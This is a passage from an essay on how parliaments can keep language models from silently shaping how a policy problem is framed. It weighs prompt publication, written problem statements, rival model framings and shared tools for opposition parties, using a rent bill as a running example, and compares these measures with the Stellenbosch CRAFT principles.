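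Prompts can show whether a frame came from the adviser or the model. If an adviser asked, "What can we do about the housing shortage?", she supplied the frame and the model built on it. If she asked why tenants were unhappy and the model replied that there were too few homes, the model supplied it. A list of rejected options would show whether the model had suggested a rent cap and someone had crossed it out. If nobody thought of a remedy, it won't be on the list, but a tenants' union that reads the list can notice that it is missing.

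If advisers had to publish their exchanges with chatbots, the volume could be a problem. An adviser who has forty exchanges of 300 words each would have to publish 12,000 words alongside a two-page briefing, after removing anything confidential. She might also stop asking useful but embarrassing questions, such as whether her minister is wrong. She could easily avoid the rule by using a chatbot on her own phone, or by repeating a request until she gets an answer she likes and publishing only that exchange.

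This measure is more practical for official tools that use the same instructions every time. Outsiders can already read the code of ThemeFinder, part of the British consultation tool. Publication still has to come before the vote for opponents to use it. For confidential bills, a parliament could let a committee with members from every party inspect the prompts, though this would leave out the tenants' union.

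### Writing the problem down before asking a model

A committee working on rents could write a one-page description of the problem and file it with a clerk before anyone consults a model. The page would cover who has the problem, what seems to cause it and how the committee knows. If the page describes evictions and the eventual bill only pays for construction, members can ask when and why the framing changed. The change may be justified, since the model could have found evidence that the committee lacked.

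Bhat found that an assistant's suggestions crowd out writers' own ideas, which indirectly supports having writers note their ideas before they see any suggestions. But Bhat didn't test this order of work, and the participants were not drafting policy for a legislature.

Writing the page might take a few hours, which a legislator without staff may not have during a brief policy window. The page can also entrench the committee's own prejudice. If it mentions only a shortage and somebody pastes it into a chatbot, the model will probably elaborate on the shortage, much as the models in the Swedish study produced arguments for the euro when prompted to. Tenants and landlords should therefore see the page before anyone gives it to a model.

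A clerk can record when the page arrived but can't know whether its author asked a chatbot about rents the night before. Even an author who has never used a chatbot may have read a ministry briefing that a model wrote. The rule therefore mostly helps people who want to protect their own judgement, and does little to stop those who want to hide their use of AI.

### Asking several models for rival framings

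Using a second model is the easiest way to look for an omission, and EPGenAI Hub should make this simple. But for a sensitive draft, users are supposed to choose only among models that run on the Parliament's own systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small. Users therefore have the fewest models to choose from when a draft is unpublished, which is also when it is easiest to change how a bill frames the problem.

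Consulting more models doesn't necessarily provide more framings, because models often frame an issue in similar ways by default. Asking a model for a different answer may help more than switching models, since such requests usually overrode the default in the IssueBench tests.

An adviser who consults a model about a bill should ask about the causes of the problem as well as the arguments for and against the bill. If she asks for arguments against a construction bill, the answer may be that it costs too much or will damage a park. If she asks which causes of high rents the bill ignores, and who would raise them, the answer is more likely to include evictions. Nobody has yet measured how well models answer such questions.

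Three models giving three framings each would produce nine framings to read. Someone in a hurry can pick the one she already preferred and report that AI supplied it, or present agreement among the models as independent confirmation. A parliament could reduce this risk by having members of different parties write the questions and by requiring the briefing to include at least one framing that the briefing's author rejects. The author may deliberately present that framing weakly, so its supporters should be able to rewrite it.

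### Giving opponents and the public the same tools

All of these measures depend on someone using the information against the government. De Vrieze warns that governments often adopt AI before their legislatures do, which widens the advantage governments already have. If a ministry can analyse 10,000 consultation responses in a day and the opposition has two researchers, the opposition will probably argue about the ministry's summary instead of checking it. With the same tool and responses, the opposition could search for evictions itself.

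Parliaments have so far made little use of AI to involve the public. Of the 72 uses of AI they had reported to the Inter-Parliamentary Union by July 2025, Unbias the News counted only seven that concerned public engagement, in Bahrain, Brazil and Italy. The list depends on what parliaments choose to report, so it is an incomplete record of how they use AI.

Some evidence suggests that wider access helps. The Estonian who found the casino loophole was outside government and parliament, but the law was public, whereas outsiders could not read the responses to Britain's water review. Equal access therefore has to include the documents and time to read them, because a government could otherwise give everyone the software but withhold the data, or release both the evening before a vote.

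Giving parties a shared AI tool for analysing letters from the public costs more than the software licences. Somebody has to remove personal details from thousands of letters, and small parties need staff who know how to question the results. Sharing one tool can also lead every party to miss the same problems, so the opposition should be able to use a different system and read the original letters.

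### What the CRAFT principles cover

Researchers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa developed the CRAFT principles to guide people who use language models in policymaking. The principles are control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) attaches a practice to each. The last column compares these practices with the five measures above.

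| Principle | Practice | Measure it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose it deliberately, and stay able to work without it | Writing the problem down first, in part |
| Rigour | Check output against original sources and human expertise | None directly |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | None directly |
| Fairness | Identify whom or what the model under-represents, and use sources beyond it | Rival framings, in part |
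| Transparency | State where and how people used the model, in more detail as its role grows | Disclosure fully, publishing prompts in part |

Fourie and colleagues want disclosure to increase as a model's role moves from improving the language to contributing to the substance. An adviser who took her explanation of high rents from a chatbot would have to disclose more than one who used a model to polish her notes, even if the first adviser wrote every word herself. Ordinary labels miss her case. This kind of transparency covers it, but she would still have to admit the chatbot's role, and nobody could easily check.

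The fairness principle is in one respect a better protection than asking several models, because it sends policymakers to sources other than AI models. For the rent bill, this could mean phoning a tenants' union. The control principle supports writing the problem down before using a model by keeping people able to do that work, but it doesn't require them to start without the model. The principles don't provide equal tools for opponents, since they apply to whoever uses the model and give outsiders no way to check that person's work.

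Fourie and colleagues disclosed that they used a language model to criticise parts of the text, write the first draft of their summary table, and help with collecting sources, combining them and final editing. They checked the facts and take responsibility for the argument. This disclosure is far more informative than "AI-assisted", but readers still can't tell which sources the model failed to find. To find out, they would need the prompts or a colleague who knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing.
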